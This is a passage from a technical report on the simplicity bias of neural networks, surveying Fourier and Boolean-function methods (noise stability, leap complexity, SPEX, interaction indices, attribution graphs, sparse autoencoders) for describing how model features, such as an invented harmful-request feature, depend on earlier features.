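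The bias doesn't prevent transformers from learning small parities. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict a row of cells in which each cell's next value is the parity of three neighbouring cells. Gray never showed the model the correct output for one of the eight possible three-cell inputs. Wrong guesses for that input still caused errors several steps later, where the model did get feedback. After 50 epochs (passes through the data), only 8 of 80 runs had learned the missing output. When Gray trained longer on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

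### Noise stability

Average sensitivity measures the effect of changing one input. *Noise stability* measures what happens when many inputs change a little at once. On the ±1 scale, flip each input independently with probability $(1-\rho)/2$ and average the product of the old and new outputs. In terms of the Fourier expansion, this average is

$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f) = \sum_S \rho^{|S|} \hat f(S)^2.$$

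Terms with many inputs shrink fastest. If every input flips with probability 5%, so that $\rho = 0.9$, an AND of three inputs keeps its value 96% of the time, majority on a very large number of inputs about 86% of the time, and the parity of 100 inputs only half the time, which is no better than chance. If the noise lowers the sum from 1 to $1-\delta$, then terms of degree $T$ or higher hold at most $\delta/(1-\rho^T)$ of the weight. High noise stability therefore means that a function is close to low degree, but it doesn't limit the number of inputs, as the majority example shows.

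Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, applied a version of this measure for continuous inputs to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, using sequences of 256 tokens. Their bounds on the weight on terms of degree about 15 and above were two to ten times tighter than those from average sensitivity.

Haris and colleagues also measured how strongly the output responds to small changes in each token's representation. Influence was concentrated in a few tokens, with five to ten of the 256 each having at least a tenth of the total and together at least half. At most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total, so their comparison of this count with the 1,024 tokens that Friedgut's theorem would allow means little. Every other token had some influence too, so the output was not strictly a junta.

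Adding a reward for noise stability made training faster. On addition modulo 113, a network learned the general rule after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500, and the speed-up was similar for noisy parities of two or three bits. On a small collection of Wikipedia text, a model reached high accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. How stability changes with depth is less clear. In the paper's formula for a stack of ReLU layers, stability levels off at about 0.21, but in simplified transformers it fell to zero. The paper's theory leaves out residual connections, which real transformers have.

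### Learning a function one step at a time

Sensitivity doesn't say how gradient descent reaches a function. Each small step of training has to lower the error, so a function is easier to learn if part of it is useful before the rest is in place. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz built a measure of difficulty on this idea in 2022 and 2023. Consider the function

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

In the function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, the input $x_1$ correlates with the output on its own, so the network learns it first. Once some neurons respond to $x_1$, changing their weights on $x_2$ lowers the error through the term $x_1x_2$. After that, $x_3$ becomes useful in the same way. Functions like this one are called *staircases*. The single product $x_1x_2x_3$ is a parity, and none of its inputs correlates with the output on its own, so the network has no single input to learn first.

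A function's *leap* is the largest number of new inputs that any term of its Fourier expansion introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that largest number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase above, 3 for $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$, and $k$ for the parity of $k$ inputs. The harmful-request rule also has leap 1, as do AND and majority, whose expansions contain every input as a separate term.

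Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning a function with a small, fixed number of relevant inputs takes about $n^{\max(L,2)}$ training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the total number of inputs and $L$ is the leap. With 16,000 inputs, that is around 260 million steps for leap 1 or 2 and $10^{21}$ for leap 5. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs and a modified form of training.

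If this carries over to language models, a safety-relevant feature is unlikely to be a large parity without simpler parts. A weighted vote of thousands of features would still be possible, because each feature correlates with the result on its own. Large leaps are even less likely when each input is on much less than half the time, because then even a parity has terms with a single input, as the correlation tests for skewed inputs showed.

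### Why a model might have features for hidden concepts

A bias towards low degree may help explain why models have features for meaningful concepts. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) consider data produced by applying an arbitrary reversible code to hidden on/off variables. A network sees only the coded data and has to solve many tasks, each a function of the hidden variables. The data alone do not force it to recover those variables, because many other internal codes carry the same information.

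The degree of the tasks can decide between codes that are otherwise equally good. Suppose the hidden variables are $z_1$ and $z_2$, and another code stores $z_1$ and $z_1z_2$ instead. A task whose answer is $z_2$ has degree 1 in the hidden variables but degree 2 in the other code, where the network must multiply the two stored values. The reverse is true for a task whose answer is $z_1z_2$. If tasks of low degree in the hidden variables are more common, storing those variables makes the total degree across tasks smaller.

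Zhang and colleagues prove that, as the number of tasks grows, the solution with the lowest total degree recovers every hidden variable, though the variables may be reordered and some may have on and off swapped. The proof requires at least a small chance that a task's answer is simply one of the hidden variables. It also assumes that training finds the lowest-degree solution. They show that recovery can fail if the architecture makes the wrong functions easy to represent.

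If many predictions about a text depend in a simple way on whether a speaker is lying, this result gives a reason to expect a feature for lying, but not to expect the model to compute that feature simply. Decoding the hidden variables adds to the total complexity only once and makes every task simpler, so with enough tasks even a very complicated decoding step reduces the total. The theorem is therefore about how simply later computations use a feature, and an auditor who wants to know where the feature comes from needs a different result.

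Complicated features may also be harder to find. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output both the value of one input and the parity of four others. The networks got both right on new examples, but the single input accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the parity was practically invisible. An SAE learns by reconstructing activations, so it may well pick up simple features first and miss complicated ones. Its dictionary would then make the model's features look simpler than they are.

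### How the count grows with depth

Whether a feature has "few inputs" depends on how far upstream we look, which we have not yet specified. If every feature depends on five features one layer earlier, it can depend on 25 features two layers earlier and $5^4 = 625$ features four layers earlier. Degrees multiply too, so substituting degree-5 polynomials into a degree-5 polynomial gives a degree of up to 25, and after four layers the degree can reach 625. Both the number of inputs and the degree are smaller if features share inputs.

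Suppose each feature is the majority of five different features in the layer below, and every feature at the bottom is on half the time. One layer down, each input has an influence of 0.375. Four layers down, each of the 625 features has an influence of $0.375^4$, or about 0.02, so their total influence is about 12. This means that if we flipped them one at a time, about 12 would change the result on a typical input. 81 features are enough to explain a single decision, because three agreeing inputs out of five settle each majority and $3^4 = 81$.

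The same feature can therefore have two correct rules, one short and one long. If "dangerous substance", one of the harmful-request feature's three inputs, is itself an OR of 200 features a layer earlier, then replacing it with those features gives a rule with 202 inputs.

Describing a feature in terms of features from the layer just before it can give a trivial answer. The residual stream carries features forward, so a harmful-request feature in layer 21 may be mostly a copy of one in layer 20. It would then have a single input, which would not explain how the model detects a harmful request. A useful measurement has to take its inputs from before the layer where the feature first appears.

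Errors also accumulate. Tracing the five-input rules back through four layers takes $1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156$ rules. If each rule is right on 99% of inputs, an average of 1.6 rules are wrong on each input. Many of these errors won't change the final result, but an auditor can't assume that a chain of short rules is accurate just because each rule is.

### From input bits to safety-relevant features

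Most experiments on simplicity bias give a small transformer a string of independent bits and examine its final output. A deception feature, by contrast, is in the middle of a large model, and its inputs are rare and correlated features of text. A simple final output can also be computed from complicated intermediate features. For example, suppose each bit is ±1, one feature is the parity of 100 bits, and another is the parity of the last 99. Their product is the first bit, so the output depends on only one bit even though the features used to compute it depend on 100 and 99.

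Conversely, simple steps can produce a function that is as sensitive as possible. For example, a chain of 99 two-input parities computes the parity of 100 bits, which changes whenever any single bit flips. Gradient descent would struggle to find either network from random examples. Milder versions of both could still occur in a language model, and we can distinguish them only by measuring the links between its features.

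## How simple is a model's output as a function of the words it reads?

Researchers can measure how a model's final output depends on the words of a prompt more easily than they can measure the links between its internal features. They hide some of the words, record the output, and repeat this with thousands of other selections. Groups of a few words usually explain much of the variation in the output. But each experiment covers a single prompt, and most of its texts are missing about half their words.

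### The masking experiment

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Each of the six words can be visible or hidden behind a placeholder, which gives 64 versions of the sentence. A sentiment classifier scores how positive each version sounds. The score is a function of six on/off inputs, so it has a Fourier expansion even though it can be any real number.

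For a model that writes text, the researchers record its answer to the full prompt, then measure how probable that answer is when parts of the prompt are missing. The inputs can also be whole sentences or patches of an image.

Linear attribution methods give each word a single score. In the example, they give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although "Her acting fails to impress" is negative. Capturing the two words' combined effect requires a term for the pair.

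### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

A 100-word review has $2^{100}$ Fourier coefficients, far too many to compute. SPEX assumes that only a few are large, and uses masks designed to make those few easy to find.

SPEX first picks eight random groups of words and runs the model on all 256 masks that combinations of these groups produce. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and each of the original coefficients contributes to exactly one of them. If 118 coefficients are large and the rest are near zero, about 63% of the large ones are the only large coefficient in their sum. SPEX repeats this with three independent sets of groups, so about 95% of the large coefficients are the only large one in at least one of their three sums.

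SPEX then has to work out which words each large coefficient belongs to. Suppose one belongs to the pair "never" and "fails". If we switch "never" in all 256 masks, from visible to hidden or the reverse, the coefficient changes sign. If we switch both words, the sign stays the same. The sign therefore shows whether we switched an odd number of the group's words. Switching words one at a time would take 100 changes. SPEX instead switches sets of words taken from an error-correcting code, which needs only 40 changes and tolerates some wrong signs. Including the unchanged masks, this comes to 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries for one review. Finally, SPEX subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other sums, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum.

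The code can correct five errors, and each word in an interaction uses up one, so SPEX can't reliably find interactions among more than five words. Kang and colleagues chose this limit because most of the interactions they found involved fewer than five words.

### How much the small groups explain

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two question-answering tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting. The researchers fitted each method's approximation on one set of masks and measured how much of the output's variance it explained on 10,000 random masks.

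They also fitted the best polynomials of degree 1 to 4 where the inputs were short enough. With random masks, the share of variance that such a polynomial explains equals the share of non-constant Fourier weight on terms up to that degree. These fits therefore measure degree directly, apart from estimation error.

| Task and input length | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
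| Reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | – | – | 93% |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 66% | – | – | – | 87% |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 59% | – | – | – | 71% |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% | 87% |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 53% | – | – | – | 63% |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 44% | – | – | – | 48% |

The sentiment of a short review is close to a function of degree 2. The HotpotQA results are less simple. Terms involving up to three sentences leave 23% of the variance unexplained, even though every question in the test can be answered from at most three sentences.

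SPEX used an average of 370 terms for the shortest reviews, 118 for reviews of 64 to 127 words, and 82 for the longest. It probably misses more terms in longer reviews, because it sorts the coefficients into the same number of sums whatever the length, and it explains less of the variance as reviews get longer. The falling counts therefore don't show that long reviews are simpler. Still, the 82 terms explain 71% of the variance for reviews of more than 1,000 words, and with at most five words each, they involve at most 410 words. For DROP, SPEX is barely better than a linear fit at some lengths, and about half of the variance remains unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from larger groups or from very many weak terms.

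### A cheaper method based on decision trees

Querying a large model tens of thousands of times per prompt takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold by using another regularity, that when a group of words has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually do too. On reviews and image captions, when they removed one input from one of the largest terms, the smaller term was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

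Functions with this property resemble the staircase functions that gradient descent learns easily, and decision trees learn them easily too. ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient boosting is a standard method that builds hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.

Fourier coefficients are easy to read off a tree. Where the tree branches on a word, each term from the two branches becomes two terms. The term without the word gets half the sum of the branches' coefficients, and the term with it gets half their difference. A tree that branches on "never", and then on "fails" only if "never" is visible, therefore has a term for each word and one for the pair. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest ones. About 200 were enough to match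 the full set on reviews of 256 to 512 words.

ProxySPEX explained roughly 15 to 25% more than the LASSO, a linear method that sets most weights to zero. With the same limited number of queries, SPEX often did no better than the LASSO. But the trees ProxySPEX fits rely on smaller terms to find larger ones, and they did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-input parities with no terms for subgroups of those inputs. A successful fit by ProxySPEX is therefore evidence for a hierarchy of small terms, but the method could miss a rule that works like a parity.

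### Synergy and redundancy

For two inputs A and B, let $v$ be the output when only the listed inputs are visible. Their interaction is

$$v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither}).$$

If the output is A AND B, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If it is A OR B, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Two inputs are *synergistic* if their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and *redundant* if it is smaller.

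Kang and colleagues found both synergy and redundancy in a model that described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball". Showing the dog and the ball together raised the probability of this description by more than the sum of their separate effects, so they were synergistic. Parts of the dog were redundant, because one part already gave the model much of the information in the others.

Interactions can also reveal why a model makes a mistake. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly about 92% of the time. A linear method attributed the error to the word "trolley", which occurs twice. SPEX found a four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues,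 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is stronger evidence than masking alone because the edited prompts were ordinary text, though it concerns only one prompt.

On a HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. But as Sanchez and Yu (2026) point out in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, the annotators only listed sentences and didn't indicate how they combine. They add that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets and that complex interactions between words are hard to interpret. Yu is one of SPEX's developers.

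### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has studied a similar question since before SPEX. The group extends the interaction formula to larger sets by subtracting the effects of all smaller ones:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\big(v(T) - v(\text{neither})\big),$$

where "neither" now means that every input is hidden. Each $I(S)$ acts like an AND, because it contributes to the output only when every word in $S$ is visible. Adding up the interactions among the visible words always gives the exact change in output. That is true of any function, however complicated, so it is no evidence of simplicity. What matters is how many interactions are large.

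Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, measured this in three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They chose ten words in each sentence, which gives 1,024 possible interactions. On average, between 29 and 51 of these were at least 5% as strong as the strongest.

They also proved that interactions must be sparse under three conditions: very large groups of words have no interactions, the model's average confidence rises as more words become visible, and hiding words doesn't lower its confidence too steeply. The second condition held for 85 to 90% of sentences. The resulting upper limits were between 184 and 293 interactions, well above the measured numbers. In these calculations, the first condition ruled out only an interaction among all ten words.

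Ren and colleagues list cases where sparsity fails, including parity and large ORs. An OR of ten words is a simple rule, but it has 1,023 nonzero AND interactions. The group therefore moved to a mixture of ANDs and ORs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes the method, which splits the output for each mask into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the splits that make the interactions as sparse as possible. With ten words, the fit has 1,024 adjustable numbers, one per mask, so some of the sparsity may come from the fitting rather than the model.

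AND interactions are also sensitive to noise. Computing the interaction of a large group means adding and subtracting many outputs, so small random errors build up. Ren and colleagues calculate that the variance of the resulting error doubles with each word added to the group. Kang and colleagues use Fourier coefficients partly for this reason, since each coefficient is an average over all masks.

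Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, applied the AND-OR method to 50 open models answering multiple-choice questions. The strongest 3 to 5% of interactions reproduced the outputs closely. For their example question, which has 13 words including the options, 3% is about 490 interactions. They then made trivial changes to the prompt around the question, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Interactions among a few words were more stable than interactions among many. An auditor could therefore derive different rules for the same model from two almost identical prompts.

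### What half-hidden text can miss

A random mask hides about half of the words. For a 100-word review, the probability that it leaves at least 90 visible is less than one in ten quadrillion. Researchers therefore fit and test these approximations almost entirely on texts unlike what the model normally reads, and a good average fit doesn't guarantee a good fit near the full prompt.

Random masks can also make a function look simpler than it is. Suppose a model's answer depends on an AND of 20 words. The full prompt always triggers this rule, but a random mask does so only about one time in a million. The rule would contribute almost nothing to the variance, and 31,488 random masks would have about a 3% chance of triggering it at all.

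Removal tests partly address this problem because they start from the full prompt. Butler and colleagues used each approximation to choose which words or passages to hide, and hiding ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than hiding the linear method's. This shows that ProxySPEX's approximation finds important words in normal text, but not that it has found the whole rule.

The short lists also don't limit how many rules the model has in total. A list of 82 terms describes one review, and the next review has different words and needs a new list.

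### Neurons and attention heads as inputs

The same mathematics can describe how an output depends on components inside the model, such as neurons and attention heads, although these aren't features in the sense used here. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, treat each neuron in a layer as on or off and search for groups with large Fourier coefficients. They estimate the total weight of many groups at once and discard all of them if the total is too small.

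To avoid unnatural states, Activation Spectroscopy counts only combinations of neuron values that occur in real data and sets the function to zero everywhere else. This can make a simple function look complex. In the paper's example, the output always equals the value of one neuron. A second neuron is an exact copy of the first, the product of a third and fourth has the same value, and a fifth never changes. The product of all five then also predicts the output perfectly, so a function that copies one neuron appears to have a five-way interaction. The method filters out such duplicates before adding a neuron to a group.

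In the tenth layer of a RoBERTa language model trained to classify emotions, the method found groups of up to four neurons. Changing at least one of these groups altered the classification for 32.4% of 6,400 sentences. But changing a whole group led to a different classification from changing its neurons individually in only 0.96% of cases. In one such case, changing a single neuron altered the classification, but changing two others with it cancelled the effect.

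Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to 96 attention heads at a time in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, measuring the model's accuracy on history questions with different heads disabled. In the first three layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. In later layers, interactions mattered more, especially between heads in the same layer. Accounting for these interactions also helped the researchers choose which heads to remove with less loss of accuracy.

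A linear method may be enough to find important heads. In 2026, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compared a linear method with ProxySPEX for finding the heads that a model of the same size uses for mathematics. The linear method searched all 1,024 heads with 300 trials and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched 96 heads with 500 trials. ProxySPEX's developers had used 5,000 trials for a search of that size, so the comparison doesn't rule out interactions that only a search with more trials would find.

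## How do later features depend on earlier ones in real models?

To measure how one feature depends on others, researchers have to trace the links inside the model, because masking experiments only measure how the output depends on the input words. They can now trace these links for single prompts, and several groups have searched them for logical rules. The evidence suggests that an ordinary feature has a few strong inputs on any one prompt but many more inputs across all text. The form of the rule relating a feature to its inputs is harder to establish, because most of the methods require researchers to assume a form before they measure anything.

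### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces one output on one prompt back through the features that contributed to it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in this transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An ordinary transcoder covers one layer at a time, so it needs a new feature at every layer where the model repeats a concept. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer.

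The researchers then replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, with 10 million transcoder features, the altered model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. That is too inaccurate for studying a particular prompt, so they add back the transcoder's error on that prompt as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention pattern, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier token, and the factors by which normalisation rescales the activations, both at their values from the original model's run on that prompt.

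With these frozen, only additions and multiplications by constants separate an earlier feature $s$ from the input of a later feature $t$. The direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between them, including those through attention. The later feature is active if its contributions add up to more than its threshold.

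The full graph is too large to read. The 18-layer model had an average of 88 active features per token, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235, so even a short prompt can have millions of links. The researchers therefore keep only the nodes and links with the most influence on the output, counting indirect paths. Their default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

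For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the 27 most influential nodes gave a completeness score of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the graph accounts for all the important inputs. The score rose to 0.70 with 55 nodes, 0.83 with 137, and 0.87 with 236. A small number of nodes therefore explains most of the computation, and many weaker ones each add a little. These counts are for the whole graph, and a single feature in it has fewer inputs. Pruning ranks nodes by their effect on the output, so it can remove an input that strongly affects a feature in the middle of the model but has little effect on the next token.

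### Why a graph is not a truth table

The invented harmful-request feature is on only when "asks for instructions" and "dangerous substance" are on and "fiction" is off. On a prompt that turns it on, "fiction" has strength 0, so it contributes nothing and doesn't appear in the graph. On a prompt where "fiction" blocks it, the harmful-request feature is off and doesn't appear, so neither graph has a link between "fiction" and the harmful-request feature.

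Ameisen and colleagues encountered this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about a well-known person. They identified the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one of the two.

The graphs also can't show what form a rule takes, because the method fixes the form in advance. With attention and normalisation frozen, every transcoder feature is a linear threshold function of the earlier features' strengths. A researcher could use the weights and threshold to predict what would happen if some inputs were off, but the prediction assumes that the frozen parts wouldn't change.

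Interventions in the original model support such predictions over short distances. When Ameisen and colleagues disabled features one at a time, the size of the effect on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. They also compared the effects of such changes in the frozen model and the original. The effects agreed fairly well one layer later but diverged more with every further layer.

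Some features contribute heavily to an output without affecting which word the model chooses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for accountants was active before the model wrote the article, and it raised the probability of "an". Setting features like this one to zero lowered the probability of "an" but hardly affected prompts where the right article was "a". Only a modest share of the total influence passed through these features, and the researchers think much of the rest came from features indicating that some article should come next, which favour "a" and "an" alike. Ranking inputs by contribution could therefore put the input that determines the choice well down the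 list.

Graphs that hold attention patterns fixed leave out another part of the rule. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain the attention patterns as well. A pattern depends on pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to, so the number of possible inputs grows from the number of features to the number of pairs.

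One might hope to avoid single prompts altogether by using the part of each weight that is the same for every prompt. The trouble is that, with millions of features sharing the residual stream, many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest weights led to unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this noise by multiplying the fixed weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

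$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}.$$

Many more of the top links then made sense. But if the "fiction" feature always turns off the harmful-request feature, the two are never active together, so $\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]$ is zero and the link disappears.

### Addition, where researchers can fill in the whole table

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. These records completely describe each feature as a function of the two numbers, at least for prompts of this kind.

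Some features respond to one number, for example when it ends in 6. Others work like entries in an addition table, such as a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These feed into features for the sum. For example, the "ends in 5" feature receives input from the entry for 6 and 9 and the entry for 7 and 8. Ten ordered pairs of final digits give a sum ending in 5, so the complete rule is an OR of ten two-input ANDs, which is the tribes function from the theory of Boolean functions, with groups of two.

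The table entries are necessary because a single thresholded sum can't compute the rule. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions in these two cases add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two cases are both above the threshold, at least one of the last two must be too, so the feature would be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A rule that looks complicated in terms of distant features can therefore consist of two simple steps.

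The model also estimates the size of the sum along a separate path. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6 on 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit stayed correct because the other path still supplied it.

Even here, the researchers made mistakes when they judged features only by examples of ordinary text. They mistook the entry for 6 and 9, which is one AND, for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, which would be the OR of all ten such ANDs. They found the error by using the grid of sums, and nobody has a comparable grid for requests that might be harmful.

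### Sorting links into ANDs, ORs and sums

Disabling inputs one at a time misses ORs, and restoring them one at a time misses ANDs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses this difference to classify links. It starts with an original prompt and a slightly altered one that should produce a different answer. The first experiment runs the original prompt and swaps in activations from the altered one, link by link, to find the links that matter. The second runs the altered prompt and swaps in activations from the original. A link that matters only in the first experiment belongs to an AND, one that matters only in the second belongs to an OR, and one that matters in both belongs to a sum, which the paper calls an ADDER.

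The AND, OR and sum labels were checked in GPT-2 small by removing one or two links into the same component. For ANDs, removing two links did about as much damage as removing one. For ORs, removing one did little damage. For sums, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

The shares of AND, OR and ADDER links depended on the search method. A greedy search, which drops each link whose removal has little effect, found nearly equal numbers of the three types. A method that estimates effects from gradients found far fewer ORs. A method that learns which links to keep found mostly ADDERs and few ANDs or ORs. The paper attributes this last result to the way the method credits each link separately, so that each link in a two-input AND receives only half the credit. ADDERs contributed the most to the output with all three methods.

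These shares are weak evidence of how common each form is in language models. The labels are reliable only if the two experiments keep equally many links, which the researchers arranged by hand. If one experiment keeps many more, some sums get the wrong label. The labels also depend on which prompt counts as the original. A component that turns on only when two inputs are both on is labeled an AND if the original prompt turns both on, but an OR if the original prompt leaves both off, because either input being off is then enough to keep the component off. A parity of three inputs would be labeled a sum, because changing any one input changes the output in both experiments.

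The study also covers attention heads and whole MLPs rather than features, on three simple tasks. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In that task, ANDs mostly joined components that had different jobs and were needed together, while ORs joined components that had the same job and could replace one another. This pattern is probably more informative than the shares.

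### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) come closer to this report's question in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, because they write features as explicit rules over earlier features. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and sampled 100 features per head. For the earlier features, they used existing dictionaries of 24,576 features each.

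They describe three types of rule. A *skip-gram* rule turns a feature on when one earlier feature is active at the current token and another is active at the same token or an earlier one. For example, one feature is active at "then" if "If" came before. In an *absence* rule, an earlier feature suppresses the result. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", unless the text also contains "twitter". This happens because a token's attention weights add up to 1, so "twitter" draws attention away from "://". A *counting* rule depends on how often something occurs. For example, one feature tends to be stronger when the word "games" appears several times.

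A dictionary of this size has about 600 million possible pairs. To narrow the search, the researchers took the 100 earlier features that most directly promote the target feature and, for each of these, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs and predicted that the target feature would be active whenever at least one of the top pairs was present, which makes the prediction an OR of two-input ANDs.

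About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Adding rules raised recall, the share of active cases that the rules catch. Ranking feature pairs by gradients achieved high recall with fewer rules than ranking them by weights, but with lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the predicted activations were wrong. Features in later layers needed more rules and generally had lower combined scores for precision and recall. A hundred pairs can involve 20 to 200 different earlier features, depending on how much the pairs overlap.

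Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test was fairly easy. The active cases were those where the feature was strongest, and the inactive cases were random, so few inactive cases resembled active ones. A rule that ignored an important exception could still score well.

Such exceptions are common. The paper gives two figures for the share of first-layer features that have them, over a quarter and over a third, and absence rules become more frequent in later layers. When a text matched a feature's main skip-gram rule, the suppressing feature was also present between 5 and 25% of the time. After the researchers inserted the suppressing word into texts, the first-layer feature weakened with each copy. The role of "fiction" in the harmful-request rule is invented, but it has real counterparts even in a small model from 2019. Examples where a feature is active would rarely reveal these exceptions.

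### How many inputs does a feature have?

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) was an early, purely statistical attempt to connect features across layers. It compared all features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small on ten million tokens. Some features had a near-copy in the next layer, with a correlation of at least 0.95. A feature for panic continued through the first six layers. Such a feature has one input only because the residual stream carried it forward. More than half of the features at each layer, and about 80% in later layers, had no such match, so their origin needs explaining.

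A few later features looked like logic gates applied to earlier ones. Whenever a feature for Estonia was active, two earlier features, one for the Baltic region and one mostly for Estonian names, were almost always active too. This resembles an AND, but it doesn't show that the two earlier features are enough to activate the Estonia feature, since they might also be active together when it is off. It also doesn't show that they cause it to activate. The effects of disabling features corresponded only weakly to the correlations.

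Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, aiming to make each output feature depend on few input features. They measured dependence by calculating how much each output feature would change if an input feature changed slightly. These slopes form the *Jacobian*, and training penalised large slopes as well as errors in the rebuilt activations. Each SAE kept 32 features per token, so no output feature could have more than 32 active inputs on a token.

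SAEs trained with the penalty had far fewer large slopes than ordinary SAEs, and they reconstructed activations almost as accurately. The penalty explains only part of this sparsity, because the same method found much less of it in models with random weights. Ordinary SAEs also found less sparsity in those models, but the difference was smaller. Later features therefore seem to have few strong inputs per token partly because the model has been trained, although how few depends on the choice of dictionary.

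Most links were also simple. When Farnik and colleagues varied one input feature and held the others fixed, the output feature changed linearly in 88% of cases. In another 10%, it stayed flat up to a threshold and then changed linearly. The inputs could still interact, though. The product $x_1x_2$ is also linear in $x_1$ when $x_2$ is fixed, and for on/off inputs that product is an AND. Finding interactions requires changing two inputs together.

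Another way to get features with few inputs is to train the model with nearly all its weights set to zero. Gao and colleagues trained transformers this way and compared them with ordinary models that predict text about equally well. The smallest circuits that could still perform the test tasks were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model contained no adequate backup. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

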